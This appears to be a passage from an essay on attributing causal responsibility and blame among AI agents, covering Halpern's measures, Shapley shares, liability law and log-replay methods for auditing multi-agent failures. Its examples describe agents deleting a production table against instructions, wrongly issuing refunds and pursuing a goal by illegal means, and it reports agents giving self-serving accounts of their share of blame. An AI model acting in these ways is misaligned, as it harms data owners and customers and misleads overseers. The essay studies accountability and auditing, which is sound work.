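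Ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and one of them, nobody knows which, has live bullets. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1, and the other nine have 0. But each thought there was a one in ten chance that he had the live bullets, so each has degree of blame 1/10.

The same calculation gives A and B equal blame. Suppose each agent, just before it acted, assigned probability 1/2 to the table already being gone and 1/2 to the table still being there with no other deletion pending. In the first case its command would do nothing, and in the second it would be the sole cause of the loss. Each agent's degree of blame is therefore 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, although A's responsibility is positive and B's is 0.

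The choice of counting rule also affects blame. In another of Halpern's examples, Suzy thinks four situations are equally likely. Her degree of responsibility is 0 if the bottle is already broken, 1/2 if Billy's rock will land together with hers, and 1 if Billy won't throw. If her rock will land first, her degree of responsibility is 1 if we may hold Billy's miss fixed and 1/2 if we may not. Her blame is the average across the four situations, which is 5/8 if we may hold the miss fixed and 1/2 otherwise.

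Halpern adds that what an agent should have known may matter more than what it did know, especially in law. A doctor whose treatment kills a patient with high blood pressure may have had no idea of the side effect, but we can use the beliefs of a competent doctor instead. For a software agent, the natural starting point is the information in front of it at the time. *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026), which assigns credit to the individual steps of tool-using agents, judges each selected step in this way, without access to anything that happened later. It sorts the steps into four classes:

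- a new error, which conflicts with a fact or rule the agent could see;
- a missed correction, where the agent could see an existing problem and had a permitted way to fix it but did not;
- an inherited consequence, which follows from an earlier error without adding another;
- a successful correction.

Hindsight helps in choosing which steps to examine but is not used to judge them. By this standard, B's command is a new error if B could see the instruction not to delete production data, even though there was nothing to delete.

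Expected degree of responsibility measures how much harm an agent could expect its action to cause, but blame also requires that the agent broke a rule. If the owner of the database in that example had asked A to delete the table, A's expected degree of responsibility would be as high as before, but nobody would have done anything wrong.

### Dividing responsibility into shares

Sometimes an investigator needs shares of responsibility that add up to a whole, for instance to split the cost of restoring the table. The usual tool is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. We give every group of agents a value, such as 1 if the group could have prevented the loss and 0 if not. Then we imagine the agents joining a group one at a time and record how much each one changes the group's value. An agent's share is its average contribution over all possible joining orders.

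Baier and colleagues apply this to groups that could have avoided an outcome by acting differently while everyone else kept their actual strategies. They prove that the smallest such groups are exactly the but-for causes. In an election, the shares compare with the degrees of responsibility as follows.

| Result | Degree of responsibility of each winning vote | Shapley share of each winning vote |
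|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 7–4 | 1/2 | 1/7 |
| 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |

(For the 7–4 result, Baier and colleagues print 1/4, but seven equal shares that add up to 1 have to be 1/7.)

The Shapley value also takes into account every set through which a state could have made the difference, not just the smallest. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) compares two states of a system. The first could have made the difference through only one set with three members, and the second through hundreds of sets with four members each. A measure based on the smallest set ranks the first state higher, while the Shapley value ranks the second higher.

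In cases of redundancy, neither A nor B could have saved the table alone, but together they could. The value therefore rises from 0 to 1 only when the second agent joins. Each agent is second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets 1/2. That seems right for the two flags, which played the same part in the loss. In the case of the two commands, however, B gets as large a share as A even though B deleted nothing. Even a watchdog that stood by and never issued a command gets 1/2, since the table would have survived only if both agents had behaved differently.

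Baier and colleagues hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible. They object to how Halpern distinguishes the two, because his method holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed, which nobody decided. They ask us to imagine two assassins who shoot at the same person without knowing of each other. Physics may determine whose bullet arrives first, but they think we would hold both assassins responsible.

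The example is much more persuasive about blame than about causation. We can condemn the second assassin for trying to kill without believing that his bullet killed anyone, and criminal law has the separate offense of attempted murder for this purpose. Similarly, a split of 1/2 each may be sensible if the organization is deciding which agents to retrain, but B's share should be 0 if it wants to know what happened to the table, which is what the log records.

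When outcomes depend on chance, part of the harm may not be anyone's responsibility. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two autonomous vehicles approaching a snowy junction. If they brake, the first fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. They crash if neither stops. In fact neither brakes. The value of a group is the probability of a crash if its members act as they did and any other vehicles do their best to avoid one.

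| Vehicles that act as they did | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The first vehicle adds 0.48 if it joins first and 0.8 if it joins second, an average of 0.64. The second vehicle adds 0.08 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, an average of 0.24. The shares total 0.88, the part of the risk that the vehicles could have avoided. The remaining 0.12 comes from the snow. The first vehicle gets the larger share because its brakes work better, so it could have reduced the risk more by using them.

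This formula again gives 1/2 to each agent for the two deletion commands. The loss is certain if at least one of A and B issues its command, and it doesn't happen if neither does. Each agent adds 1 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second.

### Who could have prevented it

A share of 1/2 for an idle watchdog makes more sense as a measure of power than of contribution. Several groups of researchers separate the two. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) bases its definition of responsibility on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that an agent is responsible only if it could have prevented the outcome. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) formalizes this for decisions that agents make in turn. An agent is responsible if, at some point in the actual sequence of events,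 it had a strategy that guaranteed a different outcome whatever the others did.

By this definition, nobody is responsible for the loss of the table. A could have held back at 10:00, but that would not have guaranteed the table's survival, because B could still have deleted it. At 10:01, B could do nothing to save it. If A had held back and B had deleted the table, B alone would be responsible. An outcome for which no individual is responsible is known in the literature as a responsibility gap.

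The rules for making a decision affect whether such gaps arise. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) considers three factories that each choose a lake to dump a pollutant in. If they choose at the same time, none can know what the others will do, and the paper describes this as probably the worst arrangement for enforcing individual responsibility. If they choose in a fixed order, some sequences of choices leave exactly one factory responsible, but others still leave none responsible.

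Someone who did nothing wrong can also have the power to prevent an outcome. The paper on gaps and diffusion includes a true story about one author's uncle, who braked at a yellow light and was badly hurt when the lorry behind hit him. If the collision happens only when the car brakes and the lorry does not, the uncle could have prevented it by driving on. In Frankfurt's sense, he is then as responsible as the lorry driver, though hardly anyone would blame him for stopping.

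Baier and colleagues also consider what the players know. They represent the situation as a game tree in which players cannot tell some positions apart. A group has *strategic* responsibility if, at some point in what actually happened, it had a strategy that it could have known would avoid the outcome. It has *causal* responsibility if a different strategy would have avoided the outcome, given what the others were doing, whether or not the group could have known this.

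Their example of four bystanders shows the difference. Three accident victims need help, each bystander can help one, and the bystanders arrive in turn. The first and third help, the second and fourth do not, and a victim dies. Only the fourth has strategic responsibility, because by then it was certain that one more helper would save everyone, while the second could still hope that the others would step in. If each bystander would have acted the same way regardless of what the others did, the second and fourth are equally responsible in the causal sense, because help from either would have saved the victim who died.

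The marksmen's case shows the reverse pattern. The one with live bullets bears all the causal responsibility, but only all ten together could have been sure of sparing the prisoner. Each therefore has a strategic share of 1/10, the same as the degree of blame that Halpern calculates.

Often, someone other than the agents that acted could have prevented the outcome. Suppose the database example also has an operator who could have locked the table at 9:55, so that neither agent could delete it, but left it open. Either the operator alone or A and B together could then have guaranteed the table's survival. The three can join a group one at a time in six orders. The member who makes the group able to guarantee survival is the operator in four orders, A in one and B in one. Their strategic shares are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The operator's failure to lock the table is also a but-for cause of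 the loss, while neither agent's command is.

This is useful for deciding where to put a safeguard, but it would be a poor summary of what happened, because the agent that deleted the table gets only a quarter of the operator's share. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, by Karimian, Khan and Lesperance, defines causal responsibility, strategic responsibility and a combination of the two in one formal language for action histories. An investigator who keeps the two findings separate before combining them can report both that A deleted the table and that the operator was best placed to stop it.

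### How people judge

Halpern cites a 2010 study by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado as some evidence that people reason along the lines of 1/(k + 1). In a later study he cites, Ro'i Zultan and the same two researchers argue that people consider how many ways there are to make an event decisive as well as how few changes it takes. That favors measures like the Shapley value, or Halpern's own variant that gives the smaller voter 3/8, over the original 1/(k + 1) measure. Halpern says that a small modification would build this into his definition, and that more experiments would be needed before a court could rely on it.

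Other findings are harder to explain by counting changes. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants read about a person who gave an AI system an innocent goal, which the system pursued by illegal means. They rated the AI above the person on causality, blame, foreseeability and counterfactual judgments. Presumably the AI would not have broken the law if nobody had given it the goal, so the person's request also passes the but-for test, and both parties would have degree of responsibility 1. The participants were apparently responding to something else, perhaps which of the two chose the illegal step.

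People also judge their own part differently from other people's. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs faced a risky choice that ended in a harvest or a capture. After each round, participants divided the credit or blame between themselves and their partners. Humans claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, with a mean difference of 0.081. Language-model agents showed the same bias, but the difference was 0.031.

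A measure based purely on contribution would not easily explain that gap, because whether the round ended well or badly should not by itself change how much each player contributed. The judgments do follow contribution in another respect, since both humans and AI agents took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice, and by similar amounts (0.042 and 0.049). The formal measures capture part of how people assign responsibility, but no single formula accounts for all of these results. The experiments also give investigators a reason not to treat an agent's account of its own share of responsibility as neutral evidence.

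### The people answerable for an agent

Agents A and B can't compensate anyone for the lost table, so a court has to trace the loss to a person or organization: the developer that built an agent, the deployer that gave it access to the database, or the user who set its task. This changes the causal question, because the court is now examining that party's conduct rather than a single command.

If one company runs both agents, the preemption problem largely disappears. Removing the company's decision to give its agents permission to delete tables removes both commands, and the table survives, so the decision is an ordinary but-for cause. The same is true of a developer whose faulty model runs inside both agents, even if different companies deployed them. Preemption becomes a serious problem for liability when separate parties, each with its own fault, are responsible for A and B. Each party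 can then point out that the other's agent would have deleted the table anyway, much like the two wrongdoers in the merging-fires case.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, sort deployments in a way that matches this division:

- Under singular governance, one organization controls every agent.
- Under federated governance, several organizations share an environment and an agreed set of rules, and none can control the whole.
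- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

At each step, the available controls become harder for the deploying organization to use. The report is about who can prevent failures rather than who is liable for them, but the two are connected, because a company that could have locked the table has a weaker excuse than one whose only influence was a contract with B's owner.

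An AIhub article describes an "accountability vacuum" with three sources: no single actor controls every link in the causal chain, autonomous systems act faster than people can intervene, and the law has gaps. Divided control is less of an obstacle than it sounds, and a smaller one than redundancy, because courts regularly hold people liable who controlled only one link.

Courts must also decide whether an agent's action breaks the chain of causation back to its developer or deployer. In a legal example from Halpern, Anne negligently spills gasoline and Bob drops a cigarette in it. If Bob is careless, Anne is still a cause of the fire. If he acts maliciously, the law no longer treats her as one. *Novus actus interveniens* suits software as poorly here as it did the watchdog, though a deployer might like to compare a disobedient AI agent to the malicious Bob. Applying the doctrine would leave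 the victim with nobody to sue, and a deletion by an agent with needlessly broad permissions looks more like the foreseeable result of carelessness.

Legal standards affect the answer too. In another of Halpern's examples, a seat belt breaks in a fatal crash. People may judge the belt a cause of the death if it fell short of the required strength, but they blame the circumstances if it met the standard and broke under extreme force. For AI agents, rules on permissions, logging and testing would provide a similar baseline.

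Even with clear rules, a victim may be unable to prove what happened inside an AI system. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help such victims. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output or its failure to produce one. The defendant could have rebutted the presumption. Member states did not agree on the directive, and the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

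The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 remains, and it applies to products placed on the EU market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive eases this in two ways:

- If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
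- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely.

The defendant can rebut either presumption. Courts can also order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which could include an agent's logs, and can presume a defect if the defendant refuses.

These rules help a victim who lacks evidence. They help less when the victim has a complete log but the defendant can argue that a backup product would have done the same damage, because the directive does not define a causal link or specify what happens in that case. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover all of it from any one of them, but the court first has to find each of them liable.

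The directive probably wouldn't cover the loss of the customer table, because it compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. A company that lost the table would have to rely on its contracts or on national law, where the but-for test is often still the starting point. If an agent deleted a private person's family photographs, that person could bring a claim under the directive.

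## Running the test on the records of AI agents

Whichever law applies, the evidence about the lost table will mostly come from a log. The log of a language-model agent usually contains its instructions, the messages it received, the actions it took and the results its tools returned. The but-for test is harder to run on such a log than on rocks and railway switches, because a language model chooses its output partly at random. The same agent in the same situation may delete the table in one run and archive it in the next, so a replay gives a probability for each outcome rather than a single new history.

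### Finding the decisive step by reading the log

A common shortcut is to have a language model read the log and name the step at fault, without replaying anything. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this task with 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Experts labeled each run with one responsible agent and one decisive step. They used a version of the but-for test, in which a step is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. Among the methods tested, the best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

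Newer methods do better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that traces how information passed from step to step, selects up to four steps where the decisive error may lie, and uses a language model to judge whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the log to a language model, records the model's internal activations at each step, and trains a small network to recognize decisive steps from those activations.

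The following table gives the percentage of correct answers on the two parts of Who&When. One part has 126 runs by automatically assembled teams, and the other has 58 runs by a human-designed team.

| Method | Agent, automatic teams | Step, automatic teams | Agent, designed team | Step, designed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | Not reported | 32.0 | Not reported | 19.0 |
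| ReCast | Not reported | 45.4 | Not reported | 33.3 |
| EMFA | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |

Even the best methods pick the wrong step in half of the runs by automatic teams and in two thirds of the others.

Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026). Each of its 12,326 failed runs begins as an exact replay of a successful run, into which the researchers inject a single failure, so they know the right answer without asking experts. ReCast finds the injected error 91.4% of the time after training on other runs from the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Luna scores 63.6% without that training, so training explains only part of the difference between the benchmarks. Injected errors seem easier to find than those agents make on their own, and random guessing also does better on this benchmark, at 25.7%.

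Both benchmarks assume that each failure has one culprit, but in a case of preemption, no step meets their own criterion. Neither A's deletion command nor B's is decisive, so an expert who has to label one of them must abandon the definition. The opposite problem arises when three agents work in sequence and any of them could have prevented the failure. All three steps are then decisive, but the label covers only the first.

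*ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis without expert labels or a language model as judge. It replays the run with the suggested change and checks whether the change works. The paper acknowledges that an effective change need not address the earliest cause. Locking the customer table at 9:55, for example, would be an excellent repair, but it would not show which agent's command deleted the table.

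### Making the replay match the original run

EMFA also uses a counterfactual question, but a language model answers it by reasoning about the log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished log cannot show whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. They want investigators to restore the run at an intermediate point, change only the suspected part of the agent's history, and let the agent continue. They also want evidence that the restored run behaves like the original when left unchanged.

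Their own experiment shows why this evidence matters. They took snapshots of a simulated environment in 24 states, with tools that failed at random either 5% or 20% of the time. A fixed procedure, not a language model, chose the actions. They restored five copies from each snapshot, using the same random seed as the original run. The copies agreed with each other in all 24 states, but they diverged from the original run in 9 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 states at the 20% rate.

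The snapshots had left out the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers. All five copies therefore started from the same wrong position and made the same mistake, so comparing them with each other would never have revealed the problem. Once the researchers saved and restored the position, every copy matched the original.

An error of this kind could easily make a but-for test give the wrong result. Suppose an investigator removes A's command, replays the run, and finds that the table survives. A's command may have been necessary for the loss, or B's command may have failed in the replay because of a random tool error that did not occur in the original run. Replaying the unedited log as a control helps to distinguish the two explanations. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, the final score was the same in every replay despite differences along the way, so it is unclear how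 often such errors would change the test's result.

It also matters whether the investigator edits the agent's history or the world. If we remove A's command from the messages that B sees but leave the table missing, we learn how B responds to what it was told. To find out what would have happened without the command, we have to restore the run to a point before the table was deleted.

Many commercial models cannot replay a run exactly. According to *Causal Agent Replay*, hosted models can give different outputs even at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness, because rounding varies with how many requests the server processes together. Some recent models do not let users set the temperature. Investigators can get an exact replay from a model on their own computer if it uses a fixed seed and handles one request at a time.

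When exact replay is unavailable, the investigator has to compare groups of replays. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that *ReplayRCA* pairs each changed action with a control that repeats the original action from the same restored point. Without the control, a change would appear to have fixed a run that recovered by luck. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* examines an archive of failed runs by code-writing agents to determine which ones researchers can reconstruct well enough to analyze. Researchers have to settle this first, because a causal finding from a poor reconstruction describes a different run from the one that failed.

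### Redrawing a decision instead of deleting it

*Causal Agent Replay* uses the randomness to test a step. It keeps all earlier steps as recorded, has the same model choose again at that step, and lets the run continue to the end. It repeats this many times and calculates the share of reruns in which the bad outcome no longer occurs. It can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model, but it bases its attributions on having the same model choose again.

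In the paper's example, a customer-support agent looks up an order, wrongly decides to give a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The third step does the visible damage, but it only carries out the decision made in the second.

The size of the effect alone is not enough to identify that decision. Suppose that in this situation the agent decides 30% of the time to give the refund, and always issues it once it has decided to. The effects are then as follows.

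| Step redrawn | Chance of a refund | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 30% | 70 points |
| Deciding to refund | 30% | 70 points |
| Issuing the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The lookup is irrelevant, but it has as large an effect as the decision because redrawing it makes the agent go through all the later steps again, including the decision. The method therefore attributes the failure to the last step at which choosing again still prevents some of the failures, meaning the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. The paper calls this step the point of commitment. Here it is the decision to refund, since redrawing any later step makes no difference.

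The same rule can sometimes solve late preemption. The paper discusses single agents, but suppose we apply the rule to two agents, A and B, each of which independently decides to delete the table half of the time. In the recorded run both did, and A went first. If we redraw A's decision and let B decide afresh, the table is lost 75% of the time instead of 100%, so A's decision has an effect of 25 points. If we redraw only B's decision, the table is already gone, so the effect is zero. The last step with an effect is A's, which is the right answer. Twenty replays of A's decision could be enough to detect its effect. If the table were lost in 15 of them, a 95% confidence interval for the chance of loss would run from about 53% to 89%, which excludes 100%.

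This works only because B might have held back. If B always issues its command, redrawing A's decision never saves the table, and the test shows no effect for either step. The same is true of a watchdog that never fails. In both cases, redrawing misses the cause just as the ordinary but-for test does.

### What redrawing measures

Replacing an action with a no-op shows whether the outcome required an action. Redrawing the action measures how much the outcome depended on the agent making this choice rather than another it might have made in the same situation. The two tests can give very different numbers. Suppose that A is the only agent with access to the table, and compare two versions of it.

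| How often A deletes the table in this situation | Effect of a no-op | Effect of redrawing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of the time | 100 points | 98 points |
| 98% of the time | 100 points | 2 points |

The no-op gives the same result for both versions, because the table always survives if A does nothing. Redrawing shows whether the deletion was a rare lapse or something A usually does. If A deletes the table 98% of the time, something earlier, such as A's instructions, its training or a misleading message, made the deletion almost inevitable. An engineer should look there instead of at the step itself.

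An action can therefore be harmful even if redrawing it has only a small effect. A's command deleted the table in both versions, but redrawing makes the step look less responsible the more predictable the deletion was. An investigator should use the no-op to find out what destroyed the table, and redraw to find out whether the same thing will happen again.

Redrawing an action also makes the agent's later behavior more realistic, because it produces only actions the model could have chosen. A no-op can leave the agent in a situation it would never have produced, such as announcing that it will back up the table and then doing nothing.

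### When two steps fail together

Testing steps one at a time gives misleading totals when a failure requires two mistakes. For these cases, *Causal Agent Replay* calculates Shapley values, with steps in place of agents. A group consists of the steps that the replay holds at their recorded choices, and its value is the chance of failure when the model redraws all the other steps.

The paper checks the method on an artificial model in which the right answer is known. The outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong, and a third step is irrelevant. The expected total is 1 − q² = 0.91, where q is the chance that a redrawn step goes wrong, so q must be 0.3. The values of the groups follow from this:

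- With neither step held, both go wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.
- With one step held, the other goes wrong with probability 0.3.
- With both held, failure is certain.

The first step to join a group adds 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 and the second adds 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. Each step is equally likely to join first, so the exact share of each is the average, 0.455. The method estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the irrelevant one. The estimates add up to 0.909, close to the exact total of 0.91. On the same example, redrawing one step at a time gave effects that added up to more than the total.

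The calculation is therefore accurate when the chances are known. The paper validates it only on artificial models, so it still lacks a comparable test on real agents. The demonstrations also use simulated tools, because a replay that issued real refunds would do new damage each time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that the paper proposes reporting how often a replay matches the recorded actions but gives no figure.

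### Removing an agent while the others react

When we replay a record of several agents with one change, we must decide whether the other agents may respond to it. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), which presents a design for recording and investigating the behavior of groups of agents, proposes calculating the result both with and without their responses. The paper reports no experiments, so we can work out how its proposed measures behave only by applying them to examples.

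The *systemic effect* of an agent X is the drop in the probability of harm when the investigator suppresses X and lets all the others react freely:

v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm without X)

The *contingent effect* is the same difference, except that the investigator also pins certain other events at their recorded values. Under a version of Halpern's 2015 definition adapted to replays, X counts as a cause if it has a clear contingent effect when some set of events is pinned. An effect is clear if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval exceeds a threshold the investigator has declared.

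In the watchdog case, A's systemic effect is 0 and its contingent effect is 1 if we pin the watchdog's inaction. These match the total and state-specific effects calculated earlier, apart from the sign. HANSARD would therefore report A as a cause, along with the number of agents whose inaction the investigator had to pin (here, one) as a measure of how much redundancy there was.

HANSARD replays runs with the tool responses from the log, so that a replay does not touch any real system. This can distort the result when B's command comes a minute after A's, because the logged response to B is that there was no table to delete. If the replay returns this response after the investigator has removed A's command, it holds B's failure fixed, even if nobody intended that. The result is then the contingent effect, mislabeled as the systemic effect. In the watchdog case, the log has no response to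 return, because B never issued a command. Measuring the systemic effect properly requires a working copy of the database.

### The synergy residual

Redundancy can hide responsibility, because removing any one of several interchangeable agents leaves the outcome unchanged. Sardianos and colleagues therefore compare the effect of removing every agent at once with the sum of the effects of removing each agent alone. They call the result the synergy residual:

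ρ = (v(all) − sum of v(each agent)) / v(all)

Suppose three agents each issue a command to delete the table, and any one command is enough. If we remove a single agent, the table is still deleted, so each agent has an effect of 0. Removing all three saves the table, so v(all) = 1. The residual is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, its highest possible value, which means the deletion depended on the group but not on any single agent.

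Now suppose the three agents form a pipeline in which the first selects the table for deletion, the second approves the request and the third carries it out. Removing any one of them saves the table, so each has an effect of 1, and v(all) is still 1. The residual is (1 − 3)/1 = −2. A negative value means several agents could each have prevented the loss alone.

The following table adds two cases that combine these patterns.

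| Case | Effect of removing each agent | v(all) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three redundant agents | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Three-step pipeline | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −2 |
| One agent deletes the table, and two do unrelated work | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A planner instructs two redundant agents | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same residual, although one contains two redundant agents and the other contains none, because the planner's effect exactly cancels the sign of redundancy below it. Sardianos and colleagues say that nobody has studied how the residual behaves in such mixed cases. These examples suggest that an investigator should report the residual only alongside the individual effects.

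The residual cannot identify the cause either, because it is 1 for A and B whether B issues a late command, waits as a watchdog or sets a second flag. It is best used as a warning that one-at-a-time tests will find nothing, so the investigator has to pin events or remove agents in groups. A high value doesn't necessarily indicate wrongdoing, because engineers often add redundant agents to keep a service running.

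An investigator also has to limit the search for events to pin. If A's command had ten independent backups, an investigator who pinned at most five events at a time would find no effect. Sardianos and colleagues require the investigator to state the limit when reporting such a result. The investigator may report finding no cause within that limit, but "never exoneration".

### Clearing commands that had no effect

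Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, start at the other end, with commands that the investigator can rule out immediately. In their system, which they designed for teams of AI agents and robots, each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and declares what change the message is supposed to bring about. An investigation then has three stages:

1. **The gate.** Audita checks whether the change that each command declared really happened and contributed to the harm. It clears every command that fails this check.
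2. **Grading.** It looks for causes among the remaining commands under Halpern's 2015 definition. Each gets a degree of responsibility under Halpern's later measure, which also counts the events held fixed. Required actions that an agent failed to take can be causes too.
3. **Replay.** It removes each suspected cause, reruns the incident and checks that the risk of harm falls by a set amount. It does not report a cause that fails this test.

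The gate immediately rules out B's late command as a cause, because B declared that the command would delete the table, but it deleted nothing. The production-based definitions use this same check for a completed causal path, and it needs no counterfactual.

A's command passes the gate but is harder to confirm by replay. Audita's variables record whether agents sent messages, not whether their commands succeeded. If the replay removes A's command and keeps B's message, B deletes the table and the risk does not fall. To confirm A as the cause, the replay must also hold B's failure fixed. Otherwise Audita would correctly clear B but report no cause at all. Du and Chen prefer this kind of mistake to a false accusation, but it would leave the table's owner without an answer.

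### How well Audita performs

Du and Chen tested Audita on a team of agents that solves school math problems. A planner assigns the work, three solvers answer, an aggregator combines their answers under a fixed rule, and a verifier checks the result. The researchers injected faults into the runs and measured the total difference between the degrees of responsibility each method assigned and the true ones.

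| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.589 |
| Single-site scoring (changing one step at a time) | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Audita, full version | 0.170 |
| Audita without access to correct answers | 0.159 |

The full version has less than a third of the judge's error, but it can consult the correct answer to the math problem when it decides whether an agent did something wrong. The version without that access did slightly better, and it is the only one an investigator could use in practice. The two differ mainly when a solver follows all its rules and still makes an honest mistake, which the full version counts as a breach of duty but the true degrees do not.

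Those true degrees depend on duties as well as causes. In 138 of 145 harmful incidents, Du and Chen hold a solver and the aggregator jointly responsible, because the aggregator would have prevented the harm by fulfilling its duty. Audita received a list of duties, but the other methods in the table did not. When Du and Chen removed the duties from Audita, its error rose to 0.408, the same as for single-site scoring. The improvement on these runs therefore comes from the list of duties, and the experiment gives little evidence that Audita finds causes more accurately.

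The verdicts depend heavily on the choice of rules. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty and left the causal facts alone, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. Audita's advantage over Shapley values also depends on the model that runs the agents. With the weakest model tested, Shapley values had an error of 0.041 and Audita had an error of 0.111.

A second set of tests provides more evidence about causation. Du and Chen built CulpaBench, a benchmark of simulated robot accidents whose causes they know by design. Audita made no errors on it. The most informative tests are pairs of accidents with identical messages. In one accident, two commands reach the machinery, and either would have been enough to cause the accident. In the other, a lockout stops the second command from having any effect. A method that reads only the messages must give the same verdict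 for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. Audita can distinguish them because its record also includes what each command did.

The benchmark also has 300 accidents that nobody caused. Audita assigned no blame in these cases, while the language-model judges named a culprit every time, even though their instructions allowed the answer "none".

The results on preemption are less impressive than they look, because single-site scoring also made no errors there. It would have made errors if a backup had been ready to cause the accident. The benchmark's preemption cases thus seem to test whether a method ignores a failed command. They don't test whether it can find a cause whose removal changes nothing, such as A's command.

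Du and Chen also found that in 58.7% of runs in the older Who&When benchmark, an agent assigned to check or coordinate the work stayed silent while the decisive error took place, and the label names a different agent. Whether the silent agent shares responsibility depends on its duties, but the benchmark cannot record shared responsibility because it allows only one name per run.

### Causes outside the record

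A method can find only causes that its model includes. Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, gives the example of an agent that handles payment problems. The payment system shows a customer's payment as still pending. The agent waits, checks again, sees no change and closes the case. In fact the payment went through four minutes earlier, but the message reporting it got lost. The customer has paid but never receives the goods.

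A method that tests only the agent's actions will blame one of them. Sharma planted known causes in 545 simulated cases, of which 365 involved lost, delayed or otherwise faulty messages. A method limited to the agent's steps blamed the agent in all 365, attributing $114,383.40 in losses to it, and correcting the step it identified recovered none of the money. Sharma points out that this follows from how the method works, because it has no variable for a lost message.

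An investigator who includes the messages but tests them one at a time can still miss the cause. In 70 of the cases, two faults each sufficed for the loss, so repairing either one alone did not prevent it. Sharma therefore looks for the smallest set of messages whose joint repair prevents the loss, and this method found the planted cause in every case. Like the defused history, it removes the cause and its backups together, so it would not show which of two deletion commands took effect. The simulated agents follow fixed procedures, which makes each replay exact but leaves open how well the method would work on language models.

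Du and Chen state the same limit for Audita, whose findings of innocence are complete only if all influence between agents passes through the recorded messages. A watchdog can easily violate this condition. If B stands down because it sees that the table is gone, not because A sent it a message, the record contains no link between the two agents.

HANSARD's design deals with part of this problem. Separate recorders outside the agents' control log each model call, tool call, message, memory entry and delegated task, and number the entries in each channel so that a gap reveals a missing entry. Numbering can't reveal activity in a channel that nobody monitors, so the operator has to list the unmonitored channels in advance. The design also excludes an agent's explanation of its own behavior from the causal analysis, treating it as something to explain rather than as evidence of what happened.

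Sardianos and colleagues limit what an investigator may claim to what the record supports. An account pieced together from an ordinary log can suggest hypotheses but not prove them. With a complete and protected log, the investigator can describe what happened. A causal claim also requires replays with a stated margin of error. Naming a responsible company or person further requires independent records from systems that different parties control. If the agents run on a closed model that its provider changes without notice, the investigator may be unable to estimate what would have happened without A's command. In that case, they recommend making no causal claim.
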